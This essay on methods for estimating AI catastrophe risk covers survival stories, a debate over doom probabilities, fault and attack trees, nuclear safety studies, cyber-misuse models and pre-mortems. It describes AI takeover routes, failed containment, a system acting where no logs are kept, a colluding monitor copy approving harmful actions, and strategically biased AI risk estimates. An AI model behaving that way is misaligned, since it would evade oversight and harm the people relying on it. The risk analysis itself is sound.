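Philosophers have tried to build the whole estimate from the survival side. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of the premises turns out to be false:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
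- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that this method puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who now have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories of destruction. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) similarly describes a change from assuming survival, as debates usually do, to assuming destruction.

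Humanity survives if any one of the four survival stories succeeds, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 6.25%. Starting from the assumption of doom means that those who expect survival must make the argument, but catastrophe is still the outcome that needs several things to happen.

A very low risk estimate is still hard to defend. For four equally reliable stories to bring the risk below 0.1%, each needs at least an 82% chance of success given that the earlier ones failed. For oversight, this means being 82% sure that people could catch and disable extremely powerful systems after alignment had already failed. Cappelen and colleagues picture the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up, and note that the result depends on whether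 the holes are independent. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, Grossi (2025) warns about the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk.

### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Bentham's Bulldog's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the same structure, with five safeguards that must all fail. It puts their chances of failing at 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. The reviewer raised the last figure from 70%, which had given a total of 2.3%, after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer. The method works well here because it shows which estimate the new fact changed and by how much.

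The reviewer denied that the argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy, and noted that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply. The reviewer said the argument differs from Silver's forecast because Trump was likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas it doesn't follow that everyone dies even if developers build misaligned agents and no warning shots occur. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought the review made all three of the errors Yudkowsky had described.

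Harms's criticism that the reviewer conditioned too little has some merit, as the double counting of training methods shows. But even if every later safeguard were certain to fail whenever ordinary training fails, the total risk would be 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. To reach a higher figure, Harms, who describes himself as very pessimistic, must also dispute the reviewer's first two numbers, mainly the 70% chance that ordinary training is enough. He seems to recognise this, because he calls the reviewer's faith in such training the hardest disagreement to resolve.

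Harms had partly misread that step. The reviewer wrote "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader argued that the reviewer had used the term loosely for today's alignment methods. Harms conceded that he should have checked, and added a note that much of his section on RLHF might fail. Another commenter thought Harms's reading had been reasonable. If the broad reading is right, Harms's criticisms of RLHF are weaker, but his complaint about double counting is stronger, because in the third step the reviewer credits "more sophisticated" methods, such as training in many environments and reading a model's written reasoning, and developers already use versions of both.

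Harms also attacked the 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down. He listed five things this would take: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the reviewer's own remark that five steps at 80% have about a one in three chance of all happening. Using one in three for this safeguard raises the total from 2.6% to 4.3%.

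Harms seems to make the same mistake he accuses the reviewer of making. Five independent steps at 90% each have a 59% chance of all happening, so the length of the list doesn't show that the reviewer's 60% is too high. The steps also share a cause, since an event that kills many people would be easy to notice and would make a ban more popular. His objection to the reviewer's evidence is better. The reviewer cited the reaction to Chernobyl, and Harms points out that countries kept running nuclear plants and are still building them. He thinks governments would more likely respond to an AI disaster by closing civilian projects and racing each other with state-controlled ones.

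Harms also says the five steps leave out two routes to catastrophe, people misusing an obedient superintelligence and humans gradually losing influence as AI systems outcompete them. The reviewer had limited the 2.6% to misaligned AI and gave a separate figure of about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two risks are independent, the total is a little over 10%. The reviewer therefore chose to leave misuse out of the 2.6%, which is misleading only if quoted as the risk from AI as a whole.

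Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail, which makes extinction seem to need many things to happen. Gradual disempowerment is harder to describe as a list of failed safeguards. It can become permanent as people's dependence on AI accumulates, with no decisive incident to trigger a shutdown, and people would avoid it only by keeping the power to reverse what they had delegated. Permanent disempowerment may therefore be the default outcome even if extinction is not, although both count as existential catastrophes.

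Harms identified one omission that does affect the 2.6% estimate. Even if nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. The reviewer accepted Harms's paraphrase of the second step as "the large majority" of systems turning out aligned, which is not enough for survival if one exception can be fatal. On the reviewer's numbers, there is an 82% chance that developers build superintelligence and alignment mostly works. If a rogue system caused a catastrophe in 5% of those cases, the estimated risk would rise by 4.1 percentage points, which is more than the original estimate.

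Harms would replace the five steps with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and if they do build it, things might still turn out fine. If the shutdown is counted in the first step, the reviewer's numbers give a 15% chance that people don't build it or soon stop, and a 97% chance that misaligned AI causes no catastrophe if they go ahead. Someone who accepted each of the five original numbers might hesitate over 97%. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% if superintelligence is built is overconfident or uninformed. But he also says a catastrophe caused by misuse should count the same as one caused by a mistake, and with misuse included, the reviewer's total is already about twice that threshold.

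The reviewer also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were far too sure of extinction, and Harms replied that a 97.4% chance of avoiding it is extremely confident too. One commenter suggested that many people judge confidence by how far an estimate is from a starting point. For example, giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election would be wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to even odds. A 2.6% chance of extinction would therefore seem cautious to someone who starts out thinking extinction is very unlikely, but bold to someone who thinks survival is what needs explaining.

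### The same criticism of pessimists

Many pessimists argue that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system is powerful enough that a mistake would be fatal. Dozens of things may change between the weaker systems that developers can safely test and the first system that powerful. In their view, even if researchers foresee most of the changes, some of their solutions will fail, and a single failure would be fatal.

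Some LessWrong users have asked whether this is itself a multiple-stage fallacy. It has the same form as the claim with 24 parts, where 95% for each part gave only 29% for the whole. Similar reasoning would have implied that nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures, because the program was unlikely to learn correctly what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together and much else. But these tasks were not independent, and one general method of training solved them together. If alignment is similar, a system that has learned to behave well in many situations may also behave well in the new ones.

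The comparison with image generators supports only part of the optimists' case. It shows that one solution can fix a long list of problems, but not that anyone could find it on the first try. Early image generators made terrible pictures, and developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture does little harm. A developer's record on smaller problems would be better evidence. There is little reason to expect a team to prevent a fatal fault if it repeatedly fixes faults only after they appear, and somewhat more if it usually prevents them.

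The critical try may also not occur at a fixed moment. If people keep improving their defences, a system that could defeat today's defences might be unable to defeat those in place five years from now. A pessimist can reply that capabilities will improve faster than defences, and researchers can try to measure both rates.

Listing many alternative routes can produce the opposite error, sometimes called a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone lists 20 independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 64%. If the correct figure for each route is 1%, the true total is 18%. People seldom write this calculation out. More often, they say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and don't give a total, so critics have no individual numbers to check. A disjunctive argument goes wrong only if the analyst overestimates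 the routes' probabilities or ignores the overlap between them.

### Checking one chain against the other

Soares proposed fixing Carlsmith's method by writing down what a catastrophe requires and what survival requires, then reconciling the two probability estimates. If the outcomes are defined so that exactly one must happen, their probabilities have to add up to 100%.

Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's numbers for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative numbers for survival gets a 5.1% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival. That leaves 72.4% for neither, so at least one list must contain conditions that aren't necessary or numbers that are too low. If both products are lower bounds, the risk of catastrophe is between 5.1% and 77.5%. This range is very wide, but it reflects what this person has worked out more fairly than either product alone.

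The philosopher Leonard Dung recommends doing this on purpose, with several stories on each side. Adding up the probabilities of the stories of destruction gives a lower bound on the risk, because the analyst will have missed some stories. To avoid counting any future twice, each story's probability should cover only cases in which the earlier ones did not happen. Adding up the survival stories in the same way and subtracting the total from 100% gives an upper bound. For example, if the stories of destruction total 15% and the survival stories total 60%, the risk lies between 15% and 40%. If they total 50% and 60%, some of the numbers must be wrong, because together they exceed 100%.

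Dung thinks Cappelen and colleagues gave too little attention to one survival story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. He also argues that adding an "anything else" category doesn't help much, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. The upper bound is valid only if each survival story really ends in survival, so "most systems are aligned" would not qualify if one rogue system could kill everyone.

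Both totals have to come from separate estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a tree with four probabilities: that people develop transformative AI (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that even an aligned system is not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it (p₄). The formula for catastrophe adds two paths:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the two paths to catastrophe have probabilities of 12.5% and 6.25%, which total 18.75%. The three benign outcomes total 81.25%. These totals always add up to 100% because both are calculated from the same four probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% and 97.4% add up to 100% for the same reason. A useful check would be to have two people each estimate one side, or to have one person estimate the two sides on different days without looking at the earlier numbers.

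The two lists also need to agree on borderline cases. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. If one list counts only existential catastrophes and the other counts only futures in which people keep control, neither includes a future where AI systems rule and treat people well. The two totals will then add up to less than 100%, even if every number is right.

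## Fault trees and attack trees: counting alternative routes

Engineers use fault trees to find routes to failure that a list of scenarios has missed. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure, the "top event", back to its causes through two kinds of junction. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

### A small tree with numbers

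Suppose a hospital wants to know its chance of losing all electricity in the next year. This happens if the switchboard fails, or if the public grid and the backup supply both fail. The backup supply fails if the generator doesn't start or its fuel tank is empty. The chances are 0.2% for the switchboard, 10% for the grid, 4% for the generator and 1% for the tank, and the four events are independent.

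The analyst works from the bottom up. The backup supply fails with probability 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96%. The grid and the backup both fail with probability 10% × 4.96% = 0.496%. Combining this with the switchboard through the OR gate gives 1 − 0.998 × 0.99504 = 0.695%.

Minimal cut sets give almost the same answer and show which combinations of failures contribute to it. A cut set is a group of events that together are enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. The hospital has three minimal cut sets: the switchboard alone, the grid with the generator, and the grid with the tank. Multiplying the probabilities within each set gives 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.1%, which add up to 0.7%. The sum is slightly too high because more than one set can occur at once, but the error is small when the events are rare.

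A necessary condition is an event that appears in every minimal cut set. This tree has none, since a switchboard failure can cause a blackout while the grid is working. If the hospital installed a switchboard that never fails, a grid failure would become necessary. Carlsmith's six premises form a tree with one AND gate and a single cut set. The scenarios he left out are other cut sets.

The same tree shows that safety requires blocking at least one event in every cut set. Adding a second generator makes one of the sets less likely to occur in full. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that neither starts is 4% × 4% = 0.16%. But if a quarter of each generator's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, that chance is about 1.1%, seven times as high.

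| Minimal cut sets | One generator | Two independent generators | Two generators with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Grid and every generator | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Grid and fuel tank | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 0.32% | 0.41% |

The analyst can fix this by drawing the maintenance mistake as a separate event. The fuel tank already appears this way in the tree because both generators depend on it.

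### Attackers choose their branch

A burglar looks for the hospital's weakest point, whereas a generator fails by accident. In *Attack Trees* (1999), the security specialist Bruce Schneier adapts the fault tree to deliberate attacks by making the attacker's goal the top event. Branches can have costs as well as probabilities. The cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches' costs, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch.

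In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, so that a bribe cost $80,000, the attacker would turn to threats instead, which cost $60,000. Making bribery $60,000 more expensive would therefore make opening the safe only $40,000 more expensive.

Branch probabilities shift in the same way. Suppose an attacker can try one of three routes, with success rates of 30%, 25% and 5%, and that 90% of past attacks used the best one. If that route is blocked completely, attackers move to the next one, and their success rate falls only from about 30% to 25%. An analyst who assumed that attackers would keep choosing routes in the same proportions would wrongly expect the block to stop 90% of attacks. If the three routes were instead independent accidents with the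 same probabilities, the block would cut the total risk from 50% to 29%.

The attacker's identity also matters. Schneier points out that someone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, while someone worried about organised crime can't. Drawing the tree also often shows that people are defending the wrong branch. Users of the email encryption program PGP argued about the length of its keys, even though stealing a message from a user's computer was much easier than breaking the encryption.

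A misaligned AI system that makes plans would be more like the burglar than the generator. Blocking the route it would have taken reduces the risk only by the difference in risk between that route and its next best one.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. The engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team used event trees to lay out accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

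The team had failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, but no record of meltdowns at large commercial reactors to count. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The ranking of causes proved more useful than the total. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In March 1979, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let cooling water escape, the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

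Common causes were harder to handle. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once. If their failures had been independent, it would have been extraordinarily unlikely for so many to fail together. The study made some allowance for common causes, including a rule that took the geometric mean of two probabilities, one assuming that the parts fail independently and the other that they always fail together. For the hospital's two generators, this gives the geometric mean of 0.16% and 4%, or 0.8%. That is much better than assuming independence, but the rule doesn't depend on what the generators share.

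In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that the study's method was sound and a clear advance on earlier methods. But the group could not tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, and it was sure that the stated margins of error were too narrow. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

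AI risk modellers have no equivalent of the records on pumps and valves that Rasmussen's team had. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical method assumes engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues compare five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and find that each uses probabilities but also sets firm requirements to rule out unacceptable events.

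### Branches that nobody drew

People are bad at noticing what a tree leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches missing. Both groups divided imaginary breakdowns among the branches they saw.

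Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of breakdowns under "all other problems" and 39% in the three branches that the other group didn't see. The other group should have included those missing breakdowns in "all other problems", bringing it to about 47%, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics did better, though they raised the category only about half as much as they should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that showing one branch as two made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

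Later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirm that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still didn't fully adjust for it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for this bias and found that the main problem was which causes came to mind, and that uncertainty about where a cause belonged made it worse.

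So a branch labelled "other" is a weak safeguard, because people tend to give it too little weight. Schneier advises handing the tree to someone else and letting them add to it, over several months if necessary. Having them draw their own tree before seeing the first one would probably work even better, since the people in these experiments had trouble thinking of possibilities beyond the branches they were shown.

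### Allowing for a flawed analysis

An analyst can also estimate the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is 0.1% × 0.95 + 5% × 0.05, or about 0.35%. The possibility of a flaw accounts for more than 70% of this, so the risk would still be 0.25% even if further work reduced the model's figure to zero.

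Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the risk estimate, so a flaw doesn't always mean the risk was underestimated.

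This correction matters most for very low estimates. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind them is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, this alone adds 0.01 percentage points, 500 times the original total. Thorstad could reply that the figures already allow for being wrong, but that allowance would have to be extremely small. The formula also lowers very high estimates. A pessimist whose argument gives a 95% risk, but who sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and would estimate 30% in that case, should give an overall estimate of 88.5%.

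The risk if the analysis is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, because it can't be calculated from the analysis. In the example with the 0.1% model, a sceptic who thinks the risk is only 0.01% if the model is wrong gets a total just below 0.1%. People who start from very different views will therefore still disagree after applying the formula, but neither side can treat a calculation as certain.

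Independent arguments reduce the problem. A later analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three reasons why it could not, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. If each reason independently had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply the method to AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Their top event is a global catastrophe that such a system causes after gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world. It requires six conditions:

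- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain, which takes three steps that must all succeed. Barrett and Baum add "other" branches in several places and mark where measures such as review boards could reduce a probability. They give no probabilities because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research.

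Their most unusual device is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", for cases where nobody knows which logic applies. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. If any one measure would be enough, a problem arises only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are needed, a single failure causes a problem, which is an OR gate. Suppose each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a problem is then 0.8% under an AND gate and 76% under an OR gate, so two people who agree about every individual measure could still differ by a factor of more than ninety. Someone who considers the two gates equally likely would estimate 38%.

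AND and OR gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent and nobody containing it. If each part independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 75% under the first wording and 25% under the second.

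The tree's scope is also narrower than Carlsmith's. Barrett and Baum's model assumes that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, although they call this assumption contestable. Carlsmith, in his sixth premise, gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe, so numbers from one model can't be used directly in the other.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, made a first attempt to quantify the tree. They modelled a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about whether people could judge an AI's values, whether they could give it good ones, and whether it might develop good ones by itself. Differences between their judgements had a large effect on the estimated risk. Baum and colleagues also used the model to examine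 how strictly developers should confine an AI, and found that the answer depended on the balance between the first two questions.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to quantify an AI threat. Murray, Quarks and colleagues build nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Each model estimates annual economic damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised every factor by 20%, the damage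 would roughly double.

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success from a sequence of stages, all of which it must pass. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would clearly stop the attack, which is a test for necessary conditions. Within a stage, they distinguish between methods that an attacker must combine, methods that an attacker can try in turn, and alternatives from which an attacker can try only one. A fault tree would represent both of the last two with OR gates, but an attacker who can try every method has a better chance than one who can try only one.

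They considered full attack trees but rejected them because a tree for one typical computer network would not represent the variety of real networks, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts would have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. Using stages keeps the models small, but each expert has to average over all possible routes mentally.

The experts condition each stage only on the one before it. This agrees with the chain rule if they picture an attacker who has already passed every earlier stage. If they picture only the previous stage, they will miss part of the effect of any shared cause. In the earlier five-step example, where the true probability is 17.9%, conditioning each step on only the previous one gives 7.9%. The experts also condition on how capable the AI is, which accounts for some of what the stages have in common.

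Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. To estimate the effect of AI, the experts considered hypothetical systems that could solve progressively harder tasks from two tests of hacking ability. For each number, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and revised them. One model could require 50 estimates from each expert. The whole process took so much work that they covered only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

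For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, its probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times Claude's. The human experts may also be wrong, since nobody has measured the true values.

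A computer then combines the answers by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats random draws many times, as Bates's simulations did. In each round, it picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This preserves the links between that expert's answers, which Bates's method lost.

In seven of the nine scenarios, average damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they used none. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest increase. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario. Systems able to solve all the tasks in both tests would raise the estimated damage significantly further.

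The seven-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are not strong evidence in the other direction. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which by itself lowers the average. For example, if an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who keeps $1 million as the most likely figure but leaves out the $50 million case gets an average of about $1 million.

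The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Either assumption could make the risk look too high. The models handle rare, extremely damaging attacks poorly, which could make it look too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. They published the figures anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a specific prediction, such as a tenfold rise in damage, is much easier to test than a prediction of "significant" harm.

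Threats that have never occurred are a particular problem for this approach. If no amateur has ever attacked a certain kind of facility, the baseline number of attackers without AI is zero, and so is the baseline damage. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the modeller has to estimate the number of future attackers directly.

### Validation and coverage

Jackson and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the cyber models, published their workshop findings in September 2026. The workshop's experts suggested ways to test a risk model without past catastrophes to compare it with. One is to check how much the result changes when an uncertain input changes, since an error in an input matters little if that input barely affects the total. Another is to run trials on individual steps, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking challenge with help from an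 AI system. Neither would show that the total is right, because a model can be stable and consistent and still leave out the most important route.

The workshop did not find an objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has catalogues of attacks, coverage is partial. This weakens the case for adding detail. Jackson and colleagues warn that a finer model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when its data are poor, and many participants doubted that the extra complexity was justified.

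They recommend building several models with different structures. Even if two models give different estimates of annual damage, both might show the same one of three safeguards helping most, and that could be enough to choose it. If their rankings of the safeguards differ too, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Matching results are less reassuring if the models share sources. Models that all rely on simulated experts could share the same errors, and Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the risks of AI. A more capable system might bias its answers strategically.

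MITRE ATT&CK gives cybersecurity researchers a shared list of names for the steps attackers take, so different groups can compare and reuse parts of their models. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control or for biological and chemical weapons.

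## Pre-mortems and written failure scenarios

Analysts of AI takeover have no catalogue of attack steps, so they have to think of the steps themselves. One way is a pre-mortem, a group exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Another is to write a scenario, which describes at greater length how the world gets from today to an AI catastrophe.

### Klein's exercise

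The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including ones that would normally be impolite to raise.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then everyone else does the same in turn, until the group has recorded them all.
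5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem on software for military planners, someone who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team had the information it needed, and the exercise gave people permission to share it. A group discussing a new AI threat can't assume that its members have the information they need, because the important fact may be one that nobody knows yet.

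A pre-mortem produces a list of causes without probabilities. Even if the participants gave each cause a weight, they would be estimating the probability of that cause given a failure, P(cause|failure). A decomposition needs P(cause) and P(failure|cause). If a team thinks that 60% of failures would involve ignored alarms, the overall chance of failure could still be 0.1% or 50%.

### What the experiments measured

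Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, reports only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If someone lists 13 reasons instead of 10 and the extra three are far-fetched, they are no better at identifying the real causes.

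People still repeat the stronger version. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health research paper, describes the result as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which is even further from a count of reasons.

Several later experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. *The premortem* describes one, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. Students who did a pre-mortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as students who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. Their confidence also rose the most after they had thought of solutions.

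Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for making everyone change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task, a large effect (about 0.8 standard deviations). A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between those who did the pre-mortem in groups and those who did it alone.

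Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and it may not change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems lowered participants' confidence but also made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Participants who did a pre-mortem did no more than others to improve their results. They were explaining their own failures rather than a team's, so the finding may not fully apply to team pre-mortems. But an AI developer running a pre-mortem on its own system could easily blame a reckless rival and spend too little time on its own decisions.

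A threat model mainly needs the exercise to find causes that people would otherwise miss. The best test of whether it does is in a thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, and a related 2016 article that *The premortem* summarises. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others did a pre-mortem.

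An expert panel scored each risk without knowing which method had produced it. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This is encouraging, but the study was small, with 101 people in at most 25 teams.

Peabody's 2017 thesis, *Improving Planning*, also looked at performance. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a pre-mortem than with the standard military method, and they took no longer. Peabody also compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons among 72 people, but the pre-mortem produced more among 82 others working on a more complex and unfamiliar plan. Some of the benefit may therefore come from asking about failure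 at all, whether or not people assume it is certain.

Asking about failure doesn't always help. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. However, EFCOG, a group of contractors at US energy facilities, recommends pre-mortems as a best practice. It reviewed 39 of them from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site, though such a review is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

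There is fairly good evidence that a pre-mortem lowers confidence, and promising but limited evidence that it uncovers better reasons. None of these experiments involved an unprecedented threat.

### A pre-mortem for undetected harm

Suppose a company plans to let a capable AI system maintain the software of a payment network. A small group runs a pre-mortem, and the leader announces that the system caused severe financial damage over several months without anyone noticing. The group writes five explanations.

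| Explanation | Why the system did harm | Why nobody noticed in time |
|---|---|---|
| It pursued a goal of its own and acted only where the company kept no logs | Its own goal | No record |
| It pursued a goal of its own, and a copy of the same model, used as a monitor, approved its actions | Its own goal | Monitor saw nothing wrong |
| It misread a vague instruction and made thousands of small changes that each looked harmless | Mistake | Monitor saw nothing wrong |
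| It kept repeating an error, and staff who saw hundreds of false alarms a day dismissed the warnings | Mistake | Staff dismissed the alarm |
| An employee told it to do the damage and switched off the logs | Human instruction | No record |

In all five explanations, the system had enough access to do severe damage, took harmful actions, and people failed to recognise those actions in time. These are the necessary conditions, and in a fault tree they would go under an AND gate. The three reasons for the harmful actions would go under one OR gate, and the three reasons people didn't recognise them in time would go under another.

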